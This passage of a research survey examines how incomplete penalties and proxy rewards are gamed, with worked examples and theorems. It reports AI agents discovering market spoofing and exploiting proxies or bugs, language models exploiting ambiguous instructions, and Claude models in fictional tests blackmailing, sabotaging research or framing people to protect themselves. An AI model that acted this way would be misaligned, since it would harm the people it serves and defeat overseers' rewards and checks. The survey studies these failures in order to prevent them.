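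A preference for simple rules may help an agent generalise from patches. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of forbidden colours, so a learner that prefers the simplest rule consistent with its examples will choose it. But the simplest rule is sometimes the wrong one. Suppose the delivery robot's owner has penalised it for treading on the lawn, the flower bed and the vegetable garden. "Don't tread on plants" fits all three penalties, but so does "don't do anything the owner will notice". Armstrong similarly worried that an agent might learn to manipulate the person who corrects it.

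### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to the reward itself. The agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than a complete statement of it, and interprets that reward in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

They assume that designers usually write rewards that work well in that environment. The chance that a designer writes a particular reward is proportional to exp(*k* × *v*), where *v* is how good the resulting behaviour would be by the designer's true wishes and *k* is how reliable the designer is. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to work out which true wishes best explain the reward it was given.

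Suppose the delivery robot's designer was thinking of a garden with only a lawn and a pavement. Crossing the lawn is worth 10 and taking the pavement is worth 6, and we ignore accidents. The robot is unsure whether crossing the lawn does harm worth 8 or no harm, and equally unsure about flower beds, which this garden doesn't have. The designer could have penalised either surface, both or neither, and chose to penalise only the lawn. We set *k* at 0.5.

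With a lawn penalty, the robot takes the pavement and *v* is 6. Without one, it crosses the lawn, and *v* is 2 if the lawn matters and 10 if it doesn't. A designer who cares about the lawn therefore includes the penalty with probability e³/(e³ + e¹), or 88%. One who doesn't care includes it with probability e³/(e³ + e⁵), or 12%. The robot started with even odds, so seeing the penalty raises its probability that the lawn matters to 88%.

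The chance that flower beds matter stays at 50%. A penalty for crossing flower beds would have changed nothing in a garden without any, so the robot can't infer what the designer wants from the lack of a penalty.

The robot now moves to a garden with a flower bed, where crossing the bed is worth 9 before subtracting any harm. The table gives the value of each choice under four ways of planning, with the best in bold. The fourth column assumes the robot initially saw only a 20% chance that beds matter.

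| Choice | Written reward taken literally | Average, 50% chance that beds matter | Average, 20% chance that beds matter | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the lawn | 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Cross the flower bed | **9** | 5 | **7.4** | 1 |
| Take the pavement | 6 | **6** | 6 | **6** |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that averages over the plausible rewards may still trample the garden bed, depending on its starting assumptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their agent plan for the worst case among a sample of those rewards.

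They tested this in a grid world with grass, dirt and a target. The designer's reward covered these three terrains, but the test maps also contained lava. An agent that took the reward literally often walked through the lava, and the cautious agent did so less often. In another version, lava gave the same reading as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The cautious agent went to a target that registered as one on both sensors. It also avoided lava when it had only raw measurements of the ground and no category for lava. The task became much harder for every method when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the known terrains, because it classified some lava as a target.

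The researchers acknowledge that planning for the worst case also makes an agent avoid good things it has not seen before, such as a giant pot of gold. They suggest that the agent could ask the designer when it is unsure. With a 20% chance that beds matter, a robot that asks first crosses the bed 80% of the time and takes the pavement 20% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4, compared with 7.4 if it crosses the bed without asking.

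The method also works only if one of the candidate rewards it considers is close to the true reward. If none of a robot's candidates penalizes crossing flower beds, the robot will never infer that it should avoid them.

Its assumption about the designer causes a problem if the flower bed was in the original garden and the designer forgot it. With only the lawn penalised, the robot would have crossed the bed there, so a designer who cared about beds would probably have written a different reward. The same calculation lowers the chance that beds matter from 50% to about 6%. The method therefore helps with things that were absent when the designer wrote the reward, but it can mislead the robot about things that were present and that the designer overlooked.

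*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the approach by combining rewards that a designer wrote separately for different environments. The designer could write one reward for a garden with a lawn and another for a garden with a flower bed. This gives the robot evidence about both surfaces, and the designer does not have to think of everything at once.

### Recognising market manipulation

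Some norms are hard to write as a list of forbidden actions because they depend on what a person intends. Spoofing, a form of market manipulation that US law prohibits, means placing bids or offers while intending to cancel them before they are carried out. A spoofer might buy shares, then place large bids just below the market price. Other traders see the apparent demand and raise their own bids. The spoofer then sells at the higher price and cancels the false bids. Each of these actions would be acceptable on its own.

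Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, taught a neural network to recognise spoofing from examples. Byrd wrote a spoofing program, ran it in a simulated stock market with about a thousand other traders, and labelled sequences of twenty actions. The network gives each sequence a score from 0 to 1. It made 37 mistakes on about 520,000 new sequences.

Byrd then put a Q-learner in the market and rewarded it for profit. It discovered spoofing by itself. To discourage this, Byrd tried two ways of using the recogniser. The first changed the reward for a profitable sale:

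reward = profit × (1 − recogniser's score)

The second left the rewards unchanged but made the agent less likely to choose actions that would raise its score. The table shows average profits and losses in dollars per simulated day. The last column covers traders who try to predict prices from other people's orders, the main victims of spoofing.

| Trading agent | Recogniser's score | Agent's profit | Order-book traders' result |
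|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rules | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
| Learner unable to spoof | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
| Unrestricted learner | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Learner with changed rewards | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |
| Learner with changed choice of actions | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |

Both methods cut the score by at least 90% and left the agent with about a third of its profit. Byrd concludes that the agent stayed profitable without learning to spoof.

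The last column gives reason for doubt, because the order-book traders still lost about 50 times as much to the guided agents as to the honest ones, and the guided agents earned about 40 times as much as the honest ones. Some of that profit may be legitimate, because the guided agents could place bids below the market price and the honest ones could not. But the guided agents may also have found a milder form of manipulation that the recogniser missed. Byrd equates spoofing with a high score from the recogniser, so the experiment can't distinguish these explanations without a second measure of manipulation that wasn't used in training.

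Byrd accepts that this kind of guidance only discourages behaviour the recogniser can detect, and suggests using several recognisers. A recogniser also learns what manipulation looks like rather than why it is harmful. A penalty based on other traders' losses would be closer to the law's purpose, but traders also lose money to honest competitors.

### Learning from sanctions

A newcomer to a community can learn its norms by seeing what people punish. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted agents to predict what a community would condemn. In 2023, Vinitsky and colleagues showed that learning agents can acquire norms from public sanctions without a central authority.

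Li and colleagues tested whether language models can do this in NormGym, their simulated community with hidden rules. A model spends 200 steps among the other agents and writes down its best guess at the norm after each step. It then enters new test episodes with its final guess, which it can no longer revise. Joint success again means reaching both goals without a violation. The figures are percentages, and the human figure is the best result on each of 25 norms.

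| Newcomer | Joint success, same layout | Joint success, new layouts | Task success, same layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 | 99.7 |
| Best human result | 88.0 | 88.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success more than doubled when the norm was known. It could usually follow a known norm, so its main difficulty was working out what the norm was.

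The models learned most from their own violations. Their guesses improved less after they saw another agent punished, and hardly at all after they saw others behave acceptably. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another social group. It kept this guess while other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, and changed it only when it was penalized itself. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 steps, although violations continued after that. Human participants more often said they had relied on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence equally.

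An agent that learns mainly from its own violations has to do some harm before it learns. This may be acceptable for a queueing rule, but not for a rule against irreversible actions.

Li and colleagues also tried to train a smaller model to infer norms. The most successful method taught it both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions. The model's joint success on new norms rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still barely revised its guesses after watching others.

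These results may understate how well models would learn ordinary norms. NormGym's rules have no purpose by design, so a model cannot use a rule's purpose to choose between guesses. Someone who sees a robot scolded for treading on tulips can guess that roses are also off limits, but an arbitrary rule about doors would not help them guess which seats are forbidden.

### Training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training Claude, Anthropic's language model, on good behaviour with training it on the reasons for that behaviour. The researchers wanted to fix a problem found in earlier tests, in which a model sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional scenarios where doing so could protect it or advance its goal.

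Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples similar to the tests, in which the assistant always resisted the temptation. The rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples in which the assistant was more likely to discuss its values and explain its choice. Training on the best of these reduced the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

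Another set of examples, quite different from the tests, showed an assistant giving thoughtful advice to a user who faced an ethical dilemma, such as whether to break a rule for a reasonable goal. Training on this set worked as well as training on 28 times as much material modelled on the tests. The model trained on the advice also did best overall in a separate automated audit. Training on cases like the tests had improved test results but not behaviour on separate audits.

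This supports Arnold and Scheutz's claim that examples of conduct are not enough, though here the missing reasons came from more data rather than an explicit logic. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasons. When the researchers skipped the last stage of preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misconduct rose to 19%, but that rewriting could have improved the answers in several ways besides their reasoning.

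Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about those principles and on stories about AI systems that behave well. In one experiment this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not focus on blackmail. Improvements from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour and so reinforced the same lessons. A reward that favoured a loophole would be a harder test, and the researchers do not believe their methods would prevent reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

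However, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that some kinds of training stayed narrow. Their successes show that broader learning is possible, but Lindsey's statement suggests that developers cannot yet rely on it.

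*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers some evidence against this view. In the study, AI agents devised training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits and on larger models. This evidence is limited because each problem already had a name and a public test, and designers want agents to learn a norm's purpose so that they can handle problems nobody has named.

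### Whether a learned purpose is another proxy

The main objection to this approach is that a learned purpose is only another proxy. An agent might pursue its mistaken idea of what a norm is for as single-mindedly as it would pursue a mistaken reward. An agent that learns from sanctions may also learn which acts get caught instead of which acts are wrong.

Inverse reward design offers a partial answer. The agent considers several candidate purposes and avoids actions that would be terrible under any of them, so it has no single proxy to exploit. This makes mistakes less harmful, as long as one of the candidates is close to the truth. But the agent will sometimes pass up a harmless shortcut or interrupt its owner with a question.

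The problem with sanctions depends partly on how the agent interprets an unpunished violation. Suppose flower beds are forbidden, but the gardener notices only one crossing in ten. A robot that expects every violation to bring a sanction would conclude from a single unpunished crossing that flower beds are allowed. A robot that starts with even odds of a ban and knows how often the gardener misses a crossing would still put the chance of a ban at 26% after ten unpunished crossings. NormGym does not test this, because every violation there brings an immediate public sanction.

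The robot can know the rule and still have no reason to follow it when nobody is looking. If it loses 8 only when the gardener notices, crossing the bed is worth 9 − 0.1 × 8 = 8.2 on average, which is more than the pavement's 6. A designer could instead subtract 8 whenever the robot predicts that the gardener would disapprove, whether or not anyone sees. Crossing the bed is then worth 1, so the robot takes the pavement. Occasional sanctions train the robot's predictions, which determine when the penalty applies.

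But the robot then has an incentive to find harmful acts that its predictor misjudges. The language models that Wong and colleagues trained against detectors did this, and Byrd's trading agents may have too. A designer can reduce the risk by freezing the predictor before training, checking the garden independently, and updating the predictor when the check contradicts it. The designer must then patch again, though one correction may now cover many related acts.

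An agent that understands purposes may also be easier to persuade to break a norm. Arnold and Scheutz cite a 1957 paper by the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza on how delinquents justify breaking rules, such as by claiming that nobody will get hurt or that a higher duty comes first. People could try the same arguments on a robot, for instance by telling the delivery robot that the owner plans to dig up the flower bed tomorrow anyway. A robot that follows a fixed list would ignore this, but one that reasons about purposes has to decide whether to believe it.

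Arnold and Scheutz propose limiting what a robot may reason about and making those limits plain to the people around it. If a customer faints in a grocery store, a doctor treating them may have to weigh medical rules against each other, but the robot that mops the floor should not.

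## Whether an incomplete set of penalties can be safe to optimise

The four views differ first on whether a gap in the penalties must do harm. Careful drafting and quick patches may be enough if a gap does harm only in unlucky cases, but not if every gap gives the agent a reason to misbehave. Several theorems bear on this question. Most rule out a general guarantee of safety, but some guarantee it under extra conditions.

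### Hackable rewards

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of rewards, such as the written one and the true one, hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. A tie under either reward doesn't count as opposite. Switching from one of these two policies to the other raises the written reward and lowers the true one.

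In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room equally. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a higher score always means that the robot has cleaned at least one more of those two rooms, which makes up for the kitchen if it is left dirty. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. An omission is safe here if the omitted rooms are together worth no more than the least valuable room the reward counts.

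The table shows the delivery robot again, with a penalty of 8 that applies to the lawn but not the flower bed. As before, the owner loses 6 from damage to the lawn and 8 from damage to the bed. In the last two columns, mud slows the robot so much that crossing the bed is worth only 2 before subtracting any damage.

| Route | Robot's reward, dry bed | Value to owner, dry bed | Robot's reward, muddy bed | Value to owner, muddy bed |
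|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 4.4 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Lawn | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Flower bed | 9 | 1 | 2 | −6 |

When the bed is dry, the pair is hackable because the robot's reward ranks the bed above the pavement and the owner does the opposite. When the bed is muddy, the penalty has the same gap, but the pair is unhackable over these three policies. The robot's reward then ties the lawn with the bed and puts both below the pavement, which the owner also likes best.

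Skalse and colleagues proved that a safe but imperfect reward of this kind exists for any true reward and any finite set of policies. It need not be trivial (giving every policy the same value) or equivalent to the true reward (ranking all policies in the same order). *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this theorem, which fails when the policies differ in only one respect. Suppose the robot can take the lawn, take the pavement or toss a coin to choose between them. Any reward must then value the coin toss halfway between the other two policies, or value all three equally. Two rewards that are not trivial therefore rank the three policies in either the same order or the reverse order.

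### Policies that choose at random

In the muddy garden, the penalties stop being safe to optimise once the robot may choose its route at random. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the pavement and the bed earns 3.2 on average, while one that always crosses the lawn earns 2. But the coin-tosser is worth −0.6 to the owner, and the lawn-crosser is worth 4.

This is an instance of the main theorem of Skalse and colleagues. Over all stochastic policies, which may choose among actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is trivial or the two are equivalent. The proof relies on a policy's value being the sum, over every action in every state, of the reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there, with later occasions counting for less. If we plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, the value under each reward rises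 fastest in one fixed direction. If these directions differ for two rewards, some step raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. When the policies fill a whole region, a small enough step of this kind from inside the region always leads to another policy. A finite set of policies has gaps between its points, so it may not contain two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders.

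The theorem still holds if we ignore bad policies and consider only those within some margin of the best score, however narrow. It also holds if we consider only policies that nearly always choose the same action in each state.

But the theorem shows only that two wrongly ranked policies exist, not that training will lead from the better one to the worse. In the muddy garden, a fully trained robot takes the pavement, so the gap does no damage. The wrong ranking matters only during training, if a robot that starts on the lawn passes through something like the coin toss before it settles on the pavement. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts behaviour that would be very good but scores badly. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters that its reward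 would undervalue this.

Even a complete list of penalties would not solve the problem for an agent that plans with a faulty model of the world. A robot whose map shows the flower bed as gravel will cross it even if its reward penalises every possible harm. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar impossibility for such models, and finds that they lack even the guarantee that rewards have over finite sets. Short plans are safer, and the paper calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before the model's errors could cause a mistake larger than a chosen size.

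### Values that compete with the written reward

Hackability does not measure how much harm a gap can do. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study that harm with a model in which a person values several things and wants as much of each as possible. Resources are too limited to increase all of them together, and the robot's reward covers only some of them.

Their example is a program that recommends content online. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the levels of these four attributes, and the sum of the squares of those levels cannot exceed 100. The reward covers only revenue and engagement, because well-being is extremely hard to measure.

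Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3, and diversity and well-being at 6, for a total of 18. As the program raises its reward, it may at first bring all four levels to 5, for a total of 20, the highest possible. But it can raise its reward further by taking resources away from diversity and well-being. If no level can go below zero, it stops when revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever optimisation settles, every level omitted from the reward is at its minimum.

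They also prove that the loss can grow without limit under two conditions:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad.
- At least one omitted level can fall far enough before it reaches its minimum.

Roughly speaking, diminishing returns produce the first condition. Suppose a robot moves effort from gardening to deliveries one unit at a time. The first unit brings in 10, the second 5 and the third 3.3, while the damage to the garden is 2, then 4, then 6. The owner gains 8 overall if the robot moves one unit and 9 if it moves two, but loses 80.7 if it moves ten, even though the robot's own reward is still rising.

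In a real garden the damage stops when every plant is dead, so the model's unlimited loss is an idealisation. The model also assumes that everything the reward omits uses resources the robot could take to raise its reward. This is true of the flower bed when it offers a shortcut, but not of the pond, which the robot has no reason to enter.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of teachers' pay to AI agents. Wang and Huang assume that an agent divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, that its evaluators check only some of them, and that the agent responds partly to the evaluation and partly to what its designer wants. They prove that such an agent always does worse than the ideal, because it puts too little effort into the aspects that the evaluators don't check.

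The loss can be small, however. Suppose two aspects matter equally, evaluators check only one, and quality rises with the square root of effort. If the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and to its designer's wishes, it puts 80% of its effort into the aspect they check and 20% into the other. Total quality is then only about 5% lower than with the even split the designer would prefer.

Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents gain tools, because tools can interact in pairs. If each tool and each pair needs its own check, five tools require 15 checks and twenty require 210. Evaluators who run two checks per tool cover two thirds of the total for five tools, but only 19% for twenty. This argument is weaker when one check covers many interactions. Inspecting the garden after each trip, for example, detects damage from any combination of tools.

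One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is a robot that holds every unmentioned level constant. It cannot harm those levels, so any gain in its reward is a real gain. They admit that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. The agents that put the vase back on the belt show how a rough version of this idea can go wrong.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is for a person to revise the reward at regular intervals. This does not help if the robot may destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, because the only safe choice is then to switch it off at once. They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted level only as far as its gains require. They prove that, under this assumption, a reward covering the things a person currently cares about most, relative to the resources those things use, produces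 real gains for a while. In the example, revenue and engagement were the right things to reward at the start. A person who stops the program when all four levels reach 5 keeps the whole gain of 2.

This is the strongest theoretical support for patching, but it depends on the robot changing the world slowly compared with how fast people notice and respond, and on it not interfering with their ability to change its reward.

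### Norms that a reward on single steps cannot express

Some norms cannot be expressed as penalties on single actions, even when the designer has forgotten nothing. Suppose the robot makes one trip in the morning and one in the afternoon, and can take a north path or a south path. The owner wants it to use each path once a day, so that neither wears out. Let N₁ and S₁ be its rewards for the two paths in the morning, and N₂ and S₂ its rewards in the afternoon. The acceptable days earn N₁ + S₂ and S₁ + N₂, and the unacceptable ones earn N₁ + N₂ and S₁ + S₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, so no choice of rewards or penalties for single trips can make both acceptable days earn more than both unacceptable ones.

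Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that there are many tasks like this. Another example they give is the task of always moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. In small random environments, they found some sets of acceptable policies that no reward could express under nearly all the conditions they tried, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed greatly from each other. They also give an efficient procedure that either finds a suitable reward for a given environment or shows that none exists.

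The designer can solve this problem by recording in the state which path the robot took in the morning, then penalising the robot for taking it again. The automata in the restraining bolts supply this kind of memory. Recording the entire past would require many more states, since ten choices between two paths produce 1,024 possible histories, but this norm only requires remembering the morning's path.

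A designer could also settle for one of the acceptable policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any deterministic policy, there is a reward that makes it the best one. The designer could give the robot 1 for taking the north path in the morning, 1 for taking the south path in the afternoon, and nothing otherwise. This works until a flood closes the north path one morning. The robot then takes the south path twice, although going south and then north would have been fine.

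Limits on the number of violations are also hard to express with a fixed penalty. In the cosine problem of Ramirez and colleagues, every fixed penalty led to one extreme or the other. The same happens if the owner will accept lawn crossings on one trip in ten. If we ignore accidents, the robot always crosses when λ is below 4 and never crosses when λ is above 4. At λ = 4, every mixture of crossing and not crossing earns 6, so the robot has no reason to cross on one trip in ten rather than at some other rate.

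Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can reproduce a designer's ranking of all policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the separate goals. Except in special cases, a single reward can't reproduce a ranking based on hard limits or strict priorities. Neufeld and colleagues could still calculate penalties that make an agent follow a ranking of norms, because their method only has to put the right policy at the top and may misrank the others. Skalse and Abate care about the whole ranking because learners in complex worlds seldom reach the best policy. Special algorithms can handle many of these goals without reducing them to one reward.

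Skalse and Abate also discuss norms about what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". The designer can express this norm in one garden by penalising the robot for entering the pond or going down the cellar steps, but the same penalties fail in a garden where the traps are elsewhere. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward expresses such a norm in every environment. Relative reachability, the measure behind some of the vase penalties, avoids this limit by calculating the penalty from what the agent can still reach.

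### Additions to a reward that never change the best policy

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a kind of addition to a reward that never changes which policies are best. The designer assigns each state a number called its potential, written Φ (phi), and the agent receives an extra reward at every step:

extra reward = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Suppose a designer tries to write a norm penalty this way by giving the flower bed a potential of −8 and everything else a potential of 0. With γ at 0.95, stepping into the bed gives a reward of 0.95 × (−8) − 0 = −7.6. Stepping out again gives 0 − (−8) = 8, which is discounted to 7.6 because it comes one step later, so it exactly cancels the penalty.

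The same cancellation happens along any route. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the extra rewards add the same constant to every policy's total reward from a given starting point. If the task can end, the final states must have a potential of zero, or the robot could gain or lose reward by choosing where to finish.

A designer can use such additions as hints, rewarding progress towards a goal without giving the agent an incentive to go in circles like the racing boat, because going back cancels the reward for moving forward. According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the choice of potential can still change how quickly an agent learns.

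A norm penalty has to change which policy is best. If the quickest route crosses the lawn, the penalty works only by making a different route the best one, so it cannot be an addition that leaves the best policy alone. *Robusta* (2021) states the theorem's other half in full. For every addition that doesn't have this form, there is some environment and some task reward in which no policy that is best with the addition was best without it. A designer wants the penalty to change behaviour, but the theorem means that no general proof can limit the change to the intended one, so the designer has to check what a given penalty does in a given environment.

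### Guarantees for limited optimisation

The impossibility results are less serious if the agent does not fully maximise its reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) found that the true reward first rose and then fell as an agent optimised the written reward in 19.3% of about 30,400 tests. The environments and rewards were mostly random, so the figure does not estimate how often a designer's penalties would fail.

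The explanation uses the same picture as the hackability theorem, with policies as points and rewards as slopes. At first the agent climbs straight up the slope of the written reward. If the true reward slopes in a roughly similar direction, it rises too. Eventually the agent reaches the edge of the region of possible policies and has to move along it, and this new direction may lower the true reward.

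Suppose the designer knows that the two slopes differ by at most an angle θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the agent should stop when each unit of movement gains less than sin θ times what it would gain going straight up the slope. At θ = 30°, for example, it should stop when its rate of gain drops below half of that maximum. The rule prevented the fall in every test but gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee disappears if the designer underestimates the angle, as one who has forgotten the flower bed probably will.

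In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) think the definition of hackability is too strict to describe the rewards people use. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require only that the written and true rewards be correlated in the situations that policy encounters. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when cars drive normally. They define reward hacking as optimising the written reward in a way that leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy.

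They prove a lower limit on the improvement in the true reward:

true gain ≥ (written gain − √(1 − *r*²) × √*D*) / *r*

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, and *r* is the correlation between the rewards. *D*, the chi-squared divergence, measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy in where it goes and what it does there. Suppose *r* is 0.8. If the written reward has gained 0.4 and *D* is 0.25, the true reward has gained at least (0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8 = 0.125. If further optimisation raises the written gain to 0.5 and *D* to 1, the lower bound falls to −0.125, which no longer guarantees an improvement.

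Keeping *D* small can protect things that no penalty covers. If the base policy crosses the flower bed on one trip in a hundred, a policy that always crosses it has a *D* of 99. If the base policy never crosses it, *D* is infinite. A robot that has to stay close to the base policy therefore keeps off the flowers, but it also avoids harmless new routes, as a robot with a list of allowed actions does. In four realistic tests, including traffic control and language model training, Laidlaw and colleagues found that limiting *D* prevented reward hacking and that the resulting policies still improved on the base policy.

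Recent work extends this approach. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct the written reward, and proves that the policy favoured by the corrected reward is no worse than the reference policy. This guarantee is weak when the reference policy is poor. If the reference policy keeps a delivery robot at home, a policy that is no worse may still never deliver a parcel.

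*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a more general bound. If the designer knows how much the written reward can overstate the true reward at each distance from the starting policy, the designer can limit the overstatement by limiting that distance. The paper leaves measuring the overstatement for a real evaluator to experiments.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also conclude in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that limits are necessary, but for very capable agents. They study fixed rewards that depend only on outcomes. Under their conditions, an agent that acts at random is harmless because causing a disaster takes skill, but a sufficiently capable agent causes one unless its designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want. They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids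 disaster and produces valuable results.

Their theorem does not cover objectives that score actions directly, as some norm penalties do. But designers usually subtract those penalties from a reward for outcomes, so the agent can still look for an unpenalised action with the same result.

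## Whether more capable learners game penalties more or less

There are reasons to expect real learners to game penalties either more or less as they improve. The theorem of Marklund and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because it concerns an agent capable enough to cause a disaster and doesn't cover how learners change as they become more capable.

Gaming a penalty often takes skill. Suppose the delivery robot has to make ten correct moves in a row to drag a dustbin across the pavement. A robot that gets each move right half the time succeeds about once in a thousand tries, so training hardly ever rewards the trick. A robot that gets each move right nine times in ten succeeds on about a third of its tries. Only the second robot is likely to find the trick, even though the reward favours the trick for both.

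On the other hand, a more capable learner can more often do the job properly, so it has less need of a shortcut. It may also understand better what the norm is for. That understanding doesn't change the reward, since a robot that knows why its owner loves tulips still earns 9 for trampling them. But it can help if it keeps the robot from ever entering the flower bed, because training can't reinforce an act the robot never tries.

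### Sudden drops in the true reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested the first prediction in simulations of road traffic, COVID response and insulin treatment, and in the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, some of which penalised a harm too lightly or left it out. They varied the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those it fell suddenly.

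One of the sudden drops came when cars controlled by the learner had to merge onto a highway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged and slowed the other traffic a little, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp.

An invented example shows why this scores well. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, and one more car merging would slow all 21 to 20 metres per second. If that car stays on the ramp, the average speed is 500/21, or 23.8 metres per second, so waiting scores higher on the proxy. Over three kilometres, merging gives every car a journey of 150 seconds. If the car on the ramp instead takes half an hour, the average journey rises to 200 seconds, even though the other 20 cars arrive sooner.

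Pan and colleagues also varied the agents' ability in other ways. Finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. More frequent infection testing, which gave the COVID agent better information, had the same effect, though the drop in true reward was slight. In a version of Riverraid with too small a penalty for jerky movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

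Greater ability sometimes improved the outcome. Another Riverraid reward encouraged the agent to stay alive while shooting as little as possible, which resembles a norm penalty on shooting. Larger networks steered better, shot less and survived longer, so they also scored more points. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start, where it could neither crash nor shoot.

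Whether the larger networks did worse in the insulin case depends on whose purpose counts. They lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they measured the true reward by the patient's costs. At the prices they used, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. A patient who cared more about safety than money might prefer the larger network.

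These experiments are good evidence that stronger optimisation can suddenly expose a flaw. But none of the agents could read a rule or ask what it was for, so the experiments don't test whether understanding a rule's purpose would stop an agent from exploiting the flaw.

### Knowing what someone means

Language models make that test possible, because researchers can ask them what a request means and then watch what they do. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, researchers told a model to keep as many of its objects as possible but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. There was no penalty. Llama 3.1 70B gave the user exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, sometimes from a stock of 10,000. When asked separately whether such a user wanted one object or more than one, it always answered more than one.

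One experiment used a card game to test whether models interpret an ambiguous rule in whichever way earns them more points. Suppose a card earns 10 points if it is a diamond and has a white background or has the letter H, and 90 points otherwise. A black heart with an H earns 10 points if the H alone is enough, but 90 if the card must also be a diamond. The researchers also swapped the payouts, so a model that always read the rule the same way would gain no advantage overall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the higher-scoring reading more than any other model tested, though far from every time.

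Within the Qwen family, larger models gave away fewer objects and earned more points in the game. But Qwen models trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek R1 mostly did not exploit the loopholes, even though the larger ones understood the requests perfectly. The instructions gave every model a goal that conflicted with the user's, so the study measures how models handle such a conflict, not how often one arises.

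### Tests that only a cheat can pass

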